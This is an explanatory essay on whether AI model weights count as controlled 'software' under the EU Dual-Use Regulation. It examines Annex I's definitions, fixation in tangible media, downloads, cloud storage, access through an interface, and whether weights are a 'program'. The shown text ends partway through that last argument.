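# The EU definition of controlled "software": tangible media, digital memory and AI model weights

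## The EU dual-use list, its definition of software, and what model weights are

European Union law controls exports of dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology that can serve both civil and military purposes. Anyone exporting an item on the EU's control list from the Union needs a licence from a national authority. The list has its own definition of "software", which is easy to apply to an ordinary computer program. It is harder to apply to an artificial intelligence model, because most of what a developer releases is a very large file of learned numbers, called the model's weights. No known ruling of an EU court settles whether such a file counts as "software" under EU export law, so an answer has to start from the words of the list and the contents of the file.

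### The Dual-Use Regulation and its list

The controls rest on the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), or the Dual-Use Regulation. It defines dual-use items very broadly, as anything that people can use for both civil and military purposes, including software and technology. A laptop, a lathe and a translation program would all qualify. The duty to get a licence comes from Article 3, not from this definition alone. Under Article 3, an exporter needs an authorisation (the Regulation's word for a licence) for "dual-use items listed in Annex I".

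The EU dual-use list is Annex I, whose 2025 edition fills nearly all of the 251 pages of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025). It has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9: nuclear materials, special materials, materials processing, electronics, computers, telecommunications and information security, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine, and aerospace and propulsion. Each category has the same five subcategories: systems, equipment and components (A); test, inspection and production equipment (B); materials (C); software (D); and technology (E), which Annex I defines as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use goods.

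Quantum computers show how the letters divide up a single subject. They joined the EU list in 2025 as entry 4A506, according to an official change note without legal force, the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). Software for developing or producing some of the items in that entry went into 4D001.b.3, and the matching technology into 4E001.b.3. The software number breaks down like this:

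- 4 is the category, computers.
- D is the subcategory, software.
- 001 is the entry. Its first digit marks the origin of the control, and 0 stands for the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods.
- b.3 is the paragraph within the entry.

A 1 as the first of the three digits stands for the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 2 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group and a 3 for the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons. Newer numbers in the 500s, such as 4A506, are for items that EU Member States agreed to control even though the international groups could not reach unanimity on them. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes this source of new entries.

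For model weights, the letter in an Annex I code matters more than the digits, because D marks software and E marks technology. If a weights file is neither, an exporter has no obvious place in Annex I to look for it.

### The yearly replacement of Annex I

The Commission replaces Annex I about once a year by delegated act, a legal text it adopts under a power given to it by the Parliament and the Council. Either institution has two months to object. The Commission used this power seven times between September 2021 and December 2025, according to its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Six of those acts changed the list of items, and the other removed Russia as a destination under the EU's general export authorisations, which are standing licences open to any exporter who meets their conditions.

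The current edition is Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/2288. The Commission announced it on 14 September 2026 and described it as an alignment with 2025 decisions by the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Australia Group and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). It appeared in the Official Journal on 19 November and took effect the next day. AEB, which makes export-control software, lists the main additions in a customer notice, *Check your material master*. They include chip-making equipment, more types of integrated circuit, certain information-security libraries and technology for developing gas turbine engine compressors. AEB does not list AI models among the additions.

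The 2026 edition may have changed the definition of "software", since AEB mentions updates to "certain technical definitions" without naming them. The 2025 changes give some reason to think the definition stayed the same. That year's change note lists nearly fifty altered definitions, many of them purely editorial, and "software" is not among them. "Program" is, but its only recorded change is an added reference to Category 1. The 2025 wording is therefore a reasonable basis for argument, although anyone classifying a real shipment should compare it with the text of 2026/2288.

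### Software, program and microprogram

In the 2025 edition, "software" means "a collection of one or more 'programs' or 'microprograms'" that is "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". The definition has one condition about content and another about recording, or fixation. Fixation raises questions about disks, working memory and downloads. For model weights, the first difficulty is whether they meet the content condition by counting as a program or microprogram.

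A "program" is "a sequence of instructions to carry out a process", in "a form executable by an electronic computer" or convertible into one. Programmers write source code, which people can read but a processor cannot run directly. Other software converts it into object code, which the processor can execute. Annex I also defines these two terms, and because the definition of "program" includes convertible forms, it covers both kinds of code, including a script that has never been run.

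In some processors, a single machine instruction such as "add" sets off a series of much smaller steps, kept in a separate store, each of which opens a path or moves a value inside the chip. Annex I describes a 'microprogram' as "a sequence of elementary instructions, maintained in a special storage", which starts to run when its reference instruction enters an instruction register, the part of a processor that holds the instruction being carried out. An ordinary file of weights on a disk has no reference instruction and is not started through an instruction register. If weights are software at all, they almost certainly have to qualify as a "program".

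Annex I puts double quotation marks around terms defined in the general list in Part I and single ones around terms defined in a local note, such as 'microprogram', which is defined directly under "software". Brackets after each general term show the categories it relates to. "Software" is marked "All", while "program" is marked only 1 and 7 (special materials and navigation). The definition of "program" still applies in Category 4, where one would first look for an AI model, because the definition of "software" applies in every category and uses "programs" in double quotation marks. The brackets seem to be an index of where the entries use a term directly, rather than a limit on where its definition applies.

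### How EU courts read a definition

The Court of Justice of the European Union has a settled method for interpreting texts of this kind. In *Merck* (1983), it held that a court must consider a provision's wording, its context and the objects of the rules it belongs to. In *CILFIT* (1982), it stressed that EU legislation exists in several equally authentic languages and that interpreting it involves comparing them. It also held there that a legal concept does not necessarily have the same meaning in EU law as in a Member State's own law. A German or French court's view of what software is under domestic copyright or tax law would therefore be of interest but would not decide the matter.

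Interpretation starts with the wording, and a definition replaces a word's everyday meaning. Annex I defines "software" in terms of "program" and "program" in terms of "instructions", but it does not define "instructions". A court would have to give that word its usual meaning in light of the surrounding text.

A lawyer who wanted a wide reading of "software", one that includes data that changes what a program does, could fairly cite the notes to the definition of "cryptographic activation", which concerns the unlocking of encryption functions in a product. According to one technical note, the mechanisms for this may be "hardware, 'software' or 'technology'", and a second note gives licence keys and digitally signed certificates as examples. A licence key is a string of characters that nobody would ordinarily call a sequence of instructions. The argument is suggestive at best, because the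 notes don't assign licence keys to software in particular, and the drafters may have been thinking of the program that checks the key.

The purpose of the Dual-Use Regulation can also support different conclusions. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs of reasons at the start, present export controls as a means of meeting international commitments on non-proliferation, regional peace and human rights. Excluding a model's weights seems to defeat that aim if they would help a foreign weapons programme as much as a listed program would. But the recitals also require updates of Annex I to conform to what Member States have accepted in the international groups, and they call on Member States to set dissuasive penalties for infringements. Exporters who face penalties must be able to tell from the text what the law covers. The Court of Justice has repeatedly refused to let purpose override clear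 and precise wording, so purpose is likely to carry much weight here only if "sequence of instructions" can be read in more than one way.

Comparing the language versions matters because they can differ in substance. In June 2026 the Commission adopted the *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), which repairs translation errors in eight languages. In Hungarian, Lithuanian, Slovak and Swedish, the definition of a nuclear reactor had contained a substantive error since an update that the Commission adopted in October 2021. For more than four years, an exporter reading the Swedish text and one reading the English text had different definitions of the same controlled item. Since *Bouchereau* (1977), the Court has given diverging versions one uniform meaning, based on the purpose and general scheme of the rules. An argument about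 weights that depends on a nuance of the English text is therefore incomplete until someone has checked the other languages.

### What a weights file contains

A neural network is a large calculation made up of many small ones, and its basic unit is the artificial neuron. A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with one further number called the bias, and applies a simple rule to the total. A common rule is a cut-off at zero: a negative total becomes 0 and a positive total stays as it is. For a neuron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, the whole calculation is

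output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b is the bias. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.8 and −0.5, and the bias is 0.1. Then

1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.5) + 0.1 = −0.1

and the cut-off turns −0.1 into an output of 0. Now change the second weight from −0.5 to −0.3 and leave everything else alone:

1 × 0.8 + 2 × (−0.3) + 0.1 = 0.3

The output is now 0.3, so a neuron that was inactive has become active. The computer multiplied, added and compared the result with zero in the same order both times, and only a stored number was different.

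A working model contains a vast number of these calculations in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next. Running it requires an architecture, inference code and weights. The architecture is the plan of the network, which sets the number of layers, the width of each and how they connect. The inference code is the program that carries out the plan. In a language model, it converts a user's text into numbers, passes them through the layers, scores every possible next fragment of text, picks one and repeats the process. The weights (which from here on include the biases) are the numbers that the code multiplies and adds.

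Programmers write the inference code, but a separate training program produces the weights. It starts from more or less random values, runs the network on a very large number of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. After many rounds, the developer saves the numbers to a file, which is what people usually mean by a model's weights.

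The weights file for a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, or 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight, with some loss of precision. The inference code is tiny by comparison and much less specific to the model. Two models with the same architecture can run on the same copy of the code, so replacing the weights file can switch the computer from translating contracts to predicting protein structures.

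The legal question is hard because people can describe the neuron accurately and still disagree about what a "sequence of instructions" has to look like. Those who think weights are software can argue that changing −0.5 to −0.3 altered what the computer did, just as editing a line of a program would. Those who disagree can reply that changing a figure in a spreadsheet also alters the result, yet nobody calls the figure an instruction. Code and numbers can also be hard to separate in practice, because some file formats store them together.

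### Classification, listing and export

Suppose a company in Lyon has trained a model and wants to send the weights to a customer in Toronto. Whether it needs a licence depends partly on whether weights are software, but also on other issues, and discussions of the subject often conflate them.

One issue is classification, meaning whether the weights are software, technology or neither. Their sensitivity makes no difference at this stage. The weights of a toy model that recognises handwritten digits are classified the same way as those of the most capable model in the world if both come in the same kind of file.

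Exporting software requires a licence under Article 3 only if an entry in Annex I describes it. A chess program is software, but no entry describes it, so it needs no such licence. Entries in subcategory D identify software by features such as its function or the equipment it serves, as 4D001.b.3 does with software for quantum computers. If weights are software, a D entry could describe them, but that doesn't mean one does. Notes in Annex I exempt some software, while a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item because of its intended use. Member States may also keep lists of their own. The Commission published a compilation of those lists in July 2026, and under Article 10 of the Regulation one state can require a licence for items on another's list, as Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains.

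Article 3 applies only to exports. If the Lyon company sends its file to a laboratory in Dresden, this is not an export because the file stays inside the customs territory of the Union, though a short list of especially sensitive items needs a licence even for transfers within it. Toronto is outside that territory, and under Article 2 of the Dual-Use Regulation, an export includes transmitting "software or technology" electronically to such a destination, even if no disk crosses a border. It also includes making the software or technology available in electronic form to people there.

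Classification can also affect whether a transfer counts as an export, because the rule on electronic transmission covers only software and technology. Article 2 defines twenty-two terms for the Regulation as a whole, but "software" is not one of them, and Annex I formally defines it only as a term "used in this Annex". A court would very probably give the word the same meaning in both places, since Article 3 works only if the two fit together. On that assumption, if a company could show that its weights were neither software nor technology, they would fall outside the entries of Annex I, and their download to Toronto would not be an export under the rule on electronic transmission. This matters for unlisted items too, because the power to demand a licence for them also depends on an export.

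## What "fixed in any tangible medium" means for hard drives, working memory and downloads

In Annex I, a program or microprogram is "software" only if it is "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". An exporter would have a weak case for saying that model weights fail this test because a download has no visible carrier, or because a memory chip loses its contents when the power goes off. The reasons apply to any computer file, so this section leaves aside whether weights are a program and looks only at where a computer keeps them.

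### The phrase word by word

Annex I does not define "fixed". In ordinary English, the word covers writing on paper but not a spoken remark. The definition of "software" sets no minimum time for a record to last, and does not require it to be permanent or to survive a power cut.

In the definition, "tangible" describes the medium rather than the program, so a program meets this requirement if it is stored on a physical object such as a disk. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's guide to export controls for research organisations, is consistent with this reading. It classes software among "intangible items" and adds that people can send such items in a tangible format, for example on a data storage device.

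"Medium of expression" describes a kind of medium, so a disk qualifies whatever is stored on it. The phrase is odd for an export control list, since "expression" suggests a novel or a painting, and an exporter could argue that model weights express nothing because no human wrote them and nobody can read them. But that argument would also exclude object code, a long string of ones and zeros that almost nobody can read, which Annex I plainly treats as software.

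The definition does not name specific media, so whether it covers modern storage depends on the word "any". A hard drive records data as tiny magnetised regions on a spinning disk. Flash storage, used in USB sticks and solid-state drives, traps electric charge in microscopic cells. Both are physical objects that hold a readable record, and it is hard to see how "any" could exclude them. The singular "medium" does not matter either. Developers often split a large weights file across several disks, but each part is still in a tangible medium, and the definition covers a "collection" anyway.

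### The list of media in the note on technical data

Annex I does give examples of media, but in a note under "technology". The note describes 'technical data', the recorded form of technology, and mentions material recorded on "other media or devices such as disk, tape, read-only memories".

The note shows that the drafters thought of computer storage as "media", and a hard drive is literally a disk. Flash storage is not listed by name, but engineers class it as a kind of erasable read-only memory, so it is closely related to the third example.

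The note also provides what is probably the best textual argument for a narrow reading that excludes working memory, though it is a weak one. Disks, tapes and read-only memories all keep their contents without power, which might suggest that a "medium" has to do so. But the words "such as" show that the list is not complete, and the examples illustrate a different term. The definition of "software" instead refers to "any" tangible medium, without giving examples. The note does not help with classification either, because storing a file on a disk does not make it technical data or software.

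### The French and German versions

The German text requires programs to be fixed "auf einem beliebigen greifbaren (Ausdrucks-)Medium", roughly "on any graspable medium (of expression)". *Beliebig* is if anything broader than "any", since it suggests that the choice of medium does not matter. The translators seem to have thought that *Ausdrucks-* ("of expression") added little, since they put it in brackets. The French text uses *support*, the usual word for whatever carries a recording, whether paper or a memory chip.

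Neither version names particular media or sets a minimum duration, so an exporter gains nothing by relying on a different language version. The European Commission's June 2026 act on translation errors did not correct the French or German text or change the definition of "software" in any language, which is weak evidence for the same conclusion.

### Where the wording comes from

The EU did not invent the phrase, which is also in the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. Those lists define software in the same way, apart from spelling "programmes" differently, as do the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group. The definition was in the EU's lists under the regulation of 2000 and under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009), and it passed from there into the present Annex I. The wording did not change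 as floppy disks and fax machines fell out of use, presumably because it mentions neither.

The EU definition's phrase "fixed in any tangible medium of expression" also appears word for word in the US Copyright Act of 1976, which protects original works fixed in this way. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, uses "fixed in some material form", so the American wording was not just the standard way to put it. "Expression" also has a function in copyright law, which protects how an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, while it has no obvious function in a list of machine tools and missile parts. The United States was also a leading member of COCOM, the Cold War committee of Western states that controlled strategic exports before Wassenaar replaced it in 1996.

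American copyright law is the likely source of the phrase, but the evidence is circumstantial. COCOM worked in confidence, and no known public drafting record shows who proposed the wording or why.

The phrase's origin in US copyright law also has limited bearing on its meaning in Annex I. The US Copyright Act separately defines "fixed", requiring a copy to be "sufficiently permanent or stable" for someone to perceive or reproduce it "for a period of more than transitory duration". Annex I uses the phrase without that definition, and for a different purpose. Fixation in copyright law helps to decide whether an author has protection and whether somebody has made a copy, while in export control it helps to separate a program, which one person can hand to another, from the ideas and skills in a programmer's head. Dozens of states, many with quite different copyright laws, have also agreed on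 the export control definition, so one state's copyright statute is a poor basis for interpreting it.

### Weights in working memory

US case law is still of some use for working memory, because US courts have had to decide what "fixed" means and EU courts have not done so for export control. Working memory, or RAM, holds the data a computer is currently using. The common type stores each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so a circuit has to refresh it many times a second, and the contents are lost when the power stops. To run a model, a computer first copies the weights from a disk into this kind of memory, often on several processors at once.

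*MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993) concerned Peak, a company that serviced computers made by MAI. When a Peak engineer switched on a customer's machine, it copied MAI's operating system from the disk into working memory. A US appeals court held that this created a copy under the Copyright Act. It reasoned that the program in memory was stable enough to count as fixed because the engineer could then read the system's error log. In 1998 Congress changed the law so that repairers could switch machines on without infringing copyright, but it did not overturn the court's view of working memory.

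A different appeals court added a limit in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). A cable company wanted to offer a video recorder that kept customers' recordings on the company's own servers. The system passed the incoming television signal through buffers, which are small temporary stores, where each piece of data stayed for no more than 1.2 seconds before new data overwrote it. The court held that the Copyright Act requires a work to be embodied in a medium and to stay there for more than a transitory period. The buffered data met only the first requirement. The judges saw no conflict with *MAI*, which they read as a case where nobody had raised the question of duration.

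A server that runs an AI model would normally meet both courts' tests. It loads the weights once and keeps them in memory for as long as the service is running, which may be weeks. A computer with too little memory for the whole model can read one layer at a time from its disk, use it and overwrite it with the next. Each layer might then stay in memory for a fraction of a second, which is close to the facts of *Cartoon Network*. But the complete set of weights is still fixed on the disk.

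The American cases are only analogies and are not binding in the EU, which has its own case law on temporary digital copies in copyright. An EU court could reach the same result without them. A technical note in Category 4 of Annex I uses the term 'main storage' for a computer's working memory and describes it as "the primary storage for data or instructions". Since working memory is described as storage in the list, it would be strange to say that a program kept there has no medium.

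Weights rarely exist only in working memory. The obvious example is a model in training whose latest weights the developer has not yet saved. Training runs can last for weeks and hardware fails, so developers save a copy to disk at regular intervals. The unsaved weights are at most a slightly newer version of those on disk. A developer could train a small model in an afternoon, send it straight from memory to a computer abroad and never save it. Even then, the weights would have been in a physical chip for minutes or hours, and Annex I does not require them to stay there longer.

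### Why a download still counts

During a download, one computer reads a file from its disk, cuts it into small packets and sends them down a cable as electrical or optical signals. The receiving computer puts the packets back in order and writes the file to its own disk. Most people would not call the signals between the two disks a fixed copy. An exporter might therefore argue that the signals crossing the border were not software, so no software was exported.

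Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, software must exist "at some point in a tangible medium", but people may transfer it by tangible or intangible means. A program therefore meets the condition if it was in a tangible medium earlier, even if it isn't in one when it crosses the border. The weights meet this condition because the company saved them on a disk in Lyon.

The guidance has limited authority because it is a recommendation, described in its recitals as non-binding, and the Commission wrote it for universities and research institutes. The Commission added further explanations of software controls after a public consultation in late 2020, but did not explain what "at some point" means. Presumably any earlier copy counts, wherever it was and whoever owned it.

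The text of the Dual-Use Regulation gives better support for the same conclusion. Article 2(2)(d), on electronic transmission, covers software as well as technology. If a program stopped being software whenever it left its disk, nobody could transmit software electronically, and the rule would never apply to software. Courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a law without effect.

The Commission's 1998 proposal for a new regulation, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1998)257*, extended export to the "transmission of technology by electronic media, fax and telephone" but did not name software. The regulation that the Council adopted in 2000 did name it. The Council may have extended the rule deliberately, or the Commission may have used "technology" loosely in 1998 and the Council may only have tidied up the wording. Either way, from 2000 onwards EU law defined software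 as fixed in a tangible medium while its export rule covered software sent without one, and the legislature evidently saw no conflict between the two.

### Transmission and making available

The 2000 rule left a gap because it covered only transmission. If a company puts a file on its internal network and gives a colleague in Toronto the password, it has sent nothing, at least until the colleague opens the file. Member States' dual-use experts addressed this situation in the Council of the European Union's *Export controls on transfers of software and technology by intangible means*, a note they agreed in December 2005. They called it an open question whether "making available" was the same as "transmission", and warned that treating them as the same could have far-reaching consequences for researchers and industry.

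The experts nevertheless suggested how a licence requirement might work. If people outside the EU could open the material as soon as it was saved to the network, the company would need a licence before saving it. If each foreign user first needed individual permission, the company would need the licence only before giving that permission. In the experts' view, an employee who opened the company's own controlled software while travelling abroad was transferring it electronically to that country, even if the employee did not intend to show it to anyone else. They compared this to carrying it across the border in a suitcase.

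The 2009 regulation settled the open question by adding "making available in an electronic form" to the rule, and Article 2(2)(d) still contains those words. This gives the rule two branches, and it is worth keeping them apart:

- Transmission depends on a destination. A company in Lyon that sends a file to a server in Virginia has transmitted it to a destination outside the Union, whoever owns the server.
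- Making available depends on people. If the same company keeps the file on a server in Paris and lets a customer in Toronto download it, the file has not yet left the Union, but the company has made it available to someone outside.

On the natural reading of the second branch, the export takes place once the customer can download the software, even if the customer never does. Under Article 2(3), the exporter is whoever "decides to transmit" the software or to make it available. For a download page, that is normally the company that put the file there.

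Recital 11 deals with cloud storage, in which a company keeps its files on a provider's computers, often in several countries. It recommends general or global licences, or "harmonised interpretations of provisions", for certain transmissions, "such as transmissions to a cloud". Recommending licences implies that sending a file to a foreign cloud can be an export, since otherwise no licence would be needed. Guidance on harmonised interpretation could still place some cloud storage outside the rule, but a recital cannot create an exception by itself, and the guidance has been slow to arrive. According to the European Commission's June 2026 report, national experts were still exchanging information in 2024 on intangible transfers and the definition of "exporter". The guidelines their group issued that year covered cyber-surveillance and the collection of licensing data.

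### A posted drive and a printout

If someone copies model weights to a drive and posts it to Toronto, the weights are fixed in a tangible medium, and the parcel goes through an ordinary customs export procedure, which Article 2(2)(a) covers. Much the same applies to an engineer who flies out with the weights on a laptop. Where the other definitions of "exporter" do not apply, Article 2(3)(c) defines the exporter as the person carrying the dual-use items in personal baggage.

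Paper is also a tangible medium, although printing a large model would be impractical. At four characters per weight and 5,000 characters per page, the 70-billion-weight model from earlier would fill 56 million pages, while a model with 100,000 weights would fill 80. The Commission's guidance gives hard-copy slides as an example of a tangible format. The definition of "program" also covers forms that a computer can convert into executable ones, so it would be difficult to exclude a printed page merely because someone has to scan it first.

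This has happened with ordinary source code. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software but had a special rule for printed material. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, therefore printed its source code in books, shipped the books to Europe and scanned thousands of pages to rebuild the program. The EU definition of software does not treat printed material differently, so an exporter of printed code or printed weights would have to find an exemption elsewhere.

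### An encrypted copy on a foreign server

Suppose the Lyon company now encrypts its weights, uploads a backup to rented storage in Virginia and keeps the only key in France. Without the key, the file looks like random data, so nobody in Virginia can read it.

The encrypted file is stored on a disk, so it is still fixed in a tangible medium. Encryption probably does not change its classification either, because if the original was a program, the company can use the key to turn the file back into that program. The dispute is over whether the upload is an export.

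In its *Proposed guidelines on export controls for intangible technology transfers* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose membership represents more than 45,000 businesses, asks the EU to declare that encrypted software or technology is not exported as long as its content remains indecipherable and inaccessible. The encryption would have to follow a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 19790, or be at least as effective. An export would take place only once the intended recipient outside the EU had gained access to the decrypted content, and the exporter would be the party that controls and hands out the keys or passwords.

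This makes practical sense because export controls exist to keep certain items from certain people, and an unreadable file is useless to them. The United States has had a comparable rule since 2016, which exempts end-to-end encrypted transfers that meet a stated standard. DIGITALEUROPE's phrase "equally or more effective cryptographic means" also appears in the American rule. But the American exemption does not cover files deliberately stored in Russia or in countries under a US arms embargo, and the proposal has no comparable exclusion.

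DIGITALEUROPE's position is less convincing as a reading of the present EU text. The branch on making software available supports it, because a company that keeps the key has not made its software available to anybody. But the branch on transmission covers software sent "to a destination outside the customs territory of the Union", which includes Virginia, and Article 2(2)(d) mentions neither encryption nor an intended recipient. Recital 11 also suggests that the legislature expected cloud uploads to need either a licence or an agreed interpretation, and DIGITALEUROPE is in effect asking for an agreed interpretation.

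There is no settled official position to compare with the proposal. DIGITALEUROPE complains that the ambiguity of "export" produces "differing interpretations" and requirements within the EU, which is consistent with the Commission's account of continuing discussions among Member States. A company storing listed software abroad should therefore ask its national authority before relying on encryption. DIGITALEUROPE says this is the authority where the exporter is located, wherever the server is.

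The proposal also has a drafting problem that particularly affects weights. For servers outside the EU, it treats software as exported when a recipient abroad downloads it "fully executable in unencrypted form". A weights file is not executable on its own, since it needs inference code to run. Read literally, the test would let a company give a foreign customer the decrypted weights of a listed model without exporting software, provided the customer already had the code. DIGITALEUROPE surely did not intend this, and its test for technology requires only that someone abroad has accessed it in unencrypted form. If the Commission adopts guidance along these lines, it would do better to use that test for both.

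### Use through an interface

Many companies never release their model weights. When a customer in Toronto asks a question of a model running on a server in Lyon, the server sends back only the answer. The weights are fixed on the server's disk and in its memory, so they meet the "fixed in any tangible medium" requirement, but the company has not transmitted them because they do not leave the building.

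Whether the company has made the weights available is a harder question. In everyday speech, people might well say that a company makes its model available online, and the customer gets much of the benefit of having the model. If the customer is a foreign weapons laboratory, the purpose of the Regulation gives some reason to treat access as an export.

The wording, however, suggests that the company is not exporting software to the customer in Toronto. A company must make the software itself available "in an electronic form", and the customer receives no software in any form. Similarly, a translation agency does not make its dictionaries available by giving customers translations. DIGITALEUROPE takes the same view of software offered as a service, which it says is not exported as long as the provider transmits no software and the user does not access the underlying code. The Council's 2005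 note does say that an employee abroad who "accessed" company software had received a transfer, but the experts were discussing a different kind of access, in which the employee could open the files on a network. DIGITALEUROPE therefore seems right. An answer that contained listed technology could still be an export of technology, whatever the status of the weights.

The position changes if someone abroad can reach the file. Suppose the Lyon company employs a system administrator in Toronto whose account can copy anything on the server. DIGITALEUROPE would find no export unless the administrator actually accesses or downloads the controlled material, reasoning that support staff generally do not have actual access to it. The approach in the 2005 note would require the company to get a licence before granting the administrator that permission. The 2005 approach fits the present text better,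 because "making available" naturally describes giving someone an opportunity, whether or not they take it. A company that wants to offer its model abroad only as a service should therefore check its administrators' accounts as carefully as its customers'.

### Is the medium an obstacle?

The requirement of a tangible medium does not prevent weights from being treated as software. To escape the definition on this ground, an exporter would have to show that the weights had never been stored on a disk, a chip or any other physical medium, and no company that trains a model and delivers copies of it could do that. The uncertainty over encrypted backups and foreign administrators concerns the meaning of "export" and applies equally to conventional programs.

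Weights easily meet the condition of being fixed in a tangible medium, but so does almost every computer file. A photograph on a memory card and a spreadsheet on a laptop both meet it, and neither is software. Whether weights are software must therefore depend on whether they are a "program".

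## Whether weights are a "program"

The main dispute over the EU definition is whether model weights, which are a very long list of numbers, can count as a program. Official guidance has not settled this. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in 2026 that states may control AI models as either software or technology, and that many states are unsure how to apply the international rules. Brockmann quotes the definition of technology but not that of software, and so does not discuss the meaning of "program".

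### The argument against coverage

The argument that weights fall outside the definition has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Only "programs" and 'microprograms' can be "software".
2. A program is a sequence of instructions, and so is a microprogram.
3. Weights are numbers that instructions operate on, and are not instructions themselves.
4. Therefore, weights on their own are not software.

The first two premises restate the definitions. The second holds even though Annex I marks "program" only for Categories 1 and 7, because those markings seem to be an index rather than a limit. The definition of "user-accessible programmability" is further evidence of this, since it is marked for Category 6 but uses "programs" in double quotation marks. Even if the definition of "program" did not apply in Category 4, a court would use the word's ordinary meaning, which in computing is also a set of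 instructions for a machine.

### Data and instructions elsewhere in Annex I

The third premise assumes that data and instructions are different, and several definitions support this. The European Commission's 2025 edition of Annex I defines a "digital computer" as equipment that can accept data, "store data or instructions", process data "by means of a stored sequence of instructions which is modifiable", and output data. The definition of "microcomputer microcircuit", a type of chip, distinguishes the two even when they are stored together. The chip executes instructions from its internal storage on data from that same storage.

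When a model runs, its weights are on the data side of this line, and the instructions come from the inference code.

But "data" and "instructions" describe roles here, and one file can have both. A program written in the programming language Python is a text file. The processor executes another program, the interpreter, which reads that text and does what each line requires. The Python file is data to the interpreter, yet it is plainly a program under Annex I. So even if inference code reads weights as data, that does not prove that they are not a program. The third premise depends on its second half, that weights are not themselves instructions, and the definition of "digital computer" does not establish that.

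The definition of "user-accessible programmability" seems more helpful. It means that a user can insert, modify or replace "programs" by means other than rewiring the machine or "the setting of function controls including entry of parameters". Engineers call weights parameters (a model with 70 billion weights is a "70-billion-parameter model"), so loading weights appears not to count as programming under this definition.

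The distinction matters for entry 6A001.a.2.c, which covers certain processing equipment for towed hydrophone arrays (lines of underwater microphones that ships tow to listen for submarines) if the equipment has user-accessible programmability. If typing in a parameter counted as programming, any such equipment with a settings menu would meet that condition.

However, the definition treats rewiring and the entry of parameters as ways of modifying a program that do not count as user-accessible programmability. Someone who thinks weights are software could argue that the drafters therefore accepted that parameters can change a program. But something that changes a program need not be a program itself, as the example of rewiring shows. The drafters were also presumably thinking of an operator entering a frequency or a threshold at a control panel, not of someone loading a 140-gigabyte file.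 The definition gives the argument against coverage some support, but less than the word "parameters" suggests.

Entries that cover a program and its data separately are better evidence. Entry 1D003 covers software that enables equipment to perform the functions of certain listed detectors, such as those that identify chemical warfare agents or traces of explosives. Entry 1E002.g covers "libraries" with the same purpose. Annex I defines a "library" (parametric technical database) as a collection of technical information that can improve a system's performance when the system refers to it.

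A detector of this kind might measure a sample's spectrum and compare it with a library of spectra from known substances. With a different library, the same program on the same detector recognises different substances. Inference code depends on weights in much the same way, and an engineer could replace the library with a small neural network trained on the same spectra. The drafters nevertheless put libraries under technology, not software.

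They did something similar with frequency changers, which can drive the motors of uranium centrifuges. Entry 3D225 covers software that enhances or releases the performance of these devices, while 3E225 covers "technology" for the same purpose "in the form of codes or keys". Entry 6E203 treats codes and keys for cameras the same way. Under 3E505, technology for making certain advanced chips includes a 'process recipe', which is "a set of conditions and parameters for a particular process step".

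These entries suggest that when the drafters wanted to control data that affects how well equipment works, they wrote an entry for the data instead of relying on the word "software". This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because the entries come from different international groups that negotiated separately, and drafters sometimes list a thing expressly to remove doubt.

The sorting is not entirely consistent either. Annex I describes a 'process design kit', which chip designers get from a manufacturer, as a "software tool", but the notes on its control status are in technology entries, and that status depends on which libraries the kit includes. According to AEB, the 2026 edition also adds certain "libraries" under information security. In computing, a library is usually a collection of reusable code, so these may have nothing in common with the databases of Category 1. It is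 still worth checking how the new entry uses the word before relying on the contrast between 1D003 and 1E002.g.

### Weights determine what the machine does

Supporters of coverage start from the fact that new weights change what the computer does, and the change can be more than a matter of degree. Take the neuron from earlier, whose output is max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), and let each input be either 0 (false) or 1 (true):

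| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Output with w₁ = 1, w₂ = 1, b = −1 | Output with w₁ = −1, w₂ = −1, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the first set of numbers, the neuron outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, which is the logical operation AND. With the second set, it outputs 1 only if neither input is 1, which is NOR. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NOR gates alone, so a large enough network of these neurons with the right weights can compute whatever a logic circuit can. On this view, weights select the operation that the machine performs, as an instruction does.

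Tracr, a compiler released by researchers at Google DeepMind in 2023, translates programs from a small programming language into weights for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It would be odd to say that there is no longer a program once Tracr has turned it into weights.

The functional argument covers too much. A car's engine controller may use a lookup table to set the amount of fuel for each speed and load, and changing the table changes how the engine runs. A thermostat set to 23 degrees behaves differently from one set to 19. A film file determines the colour of every pixel that a video player displays. If anything that determines a machine's behaviour is a program, then the table, the thermostat setting and the film file are all programs, and the words "sequence of instructions" exclude almost nothing that a computer reads.

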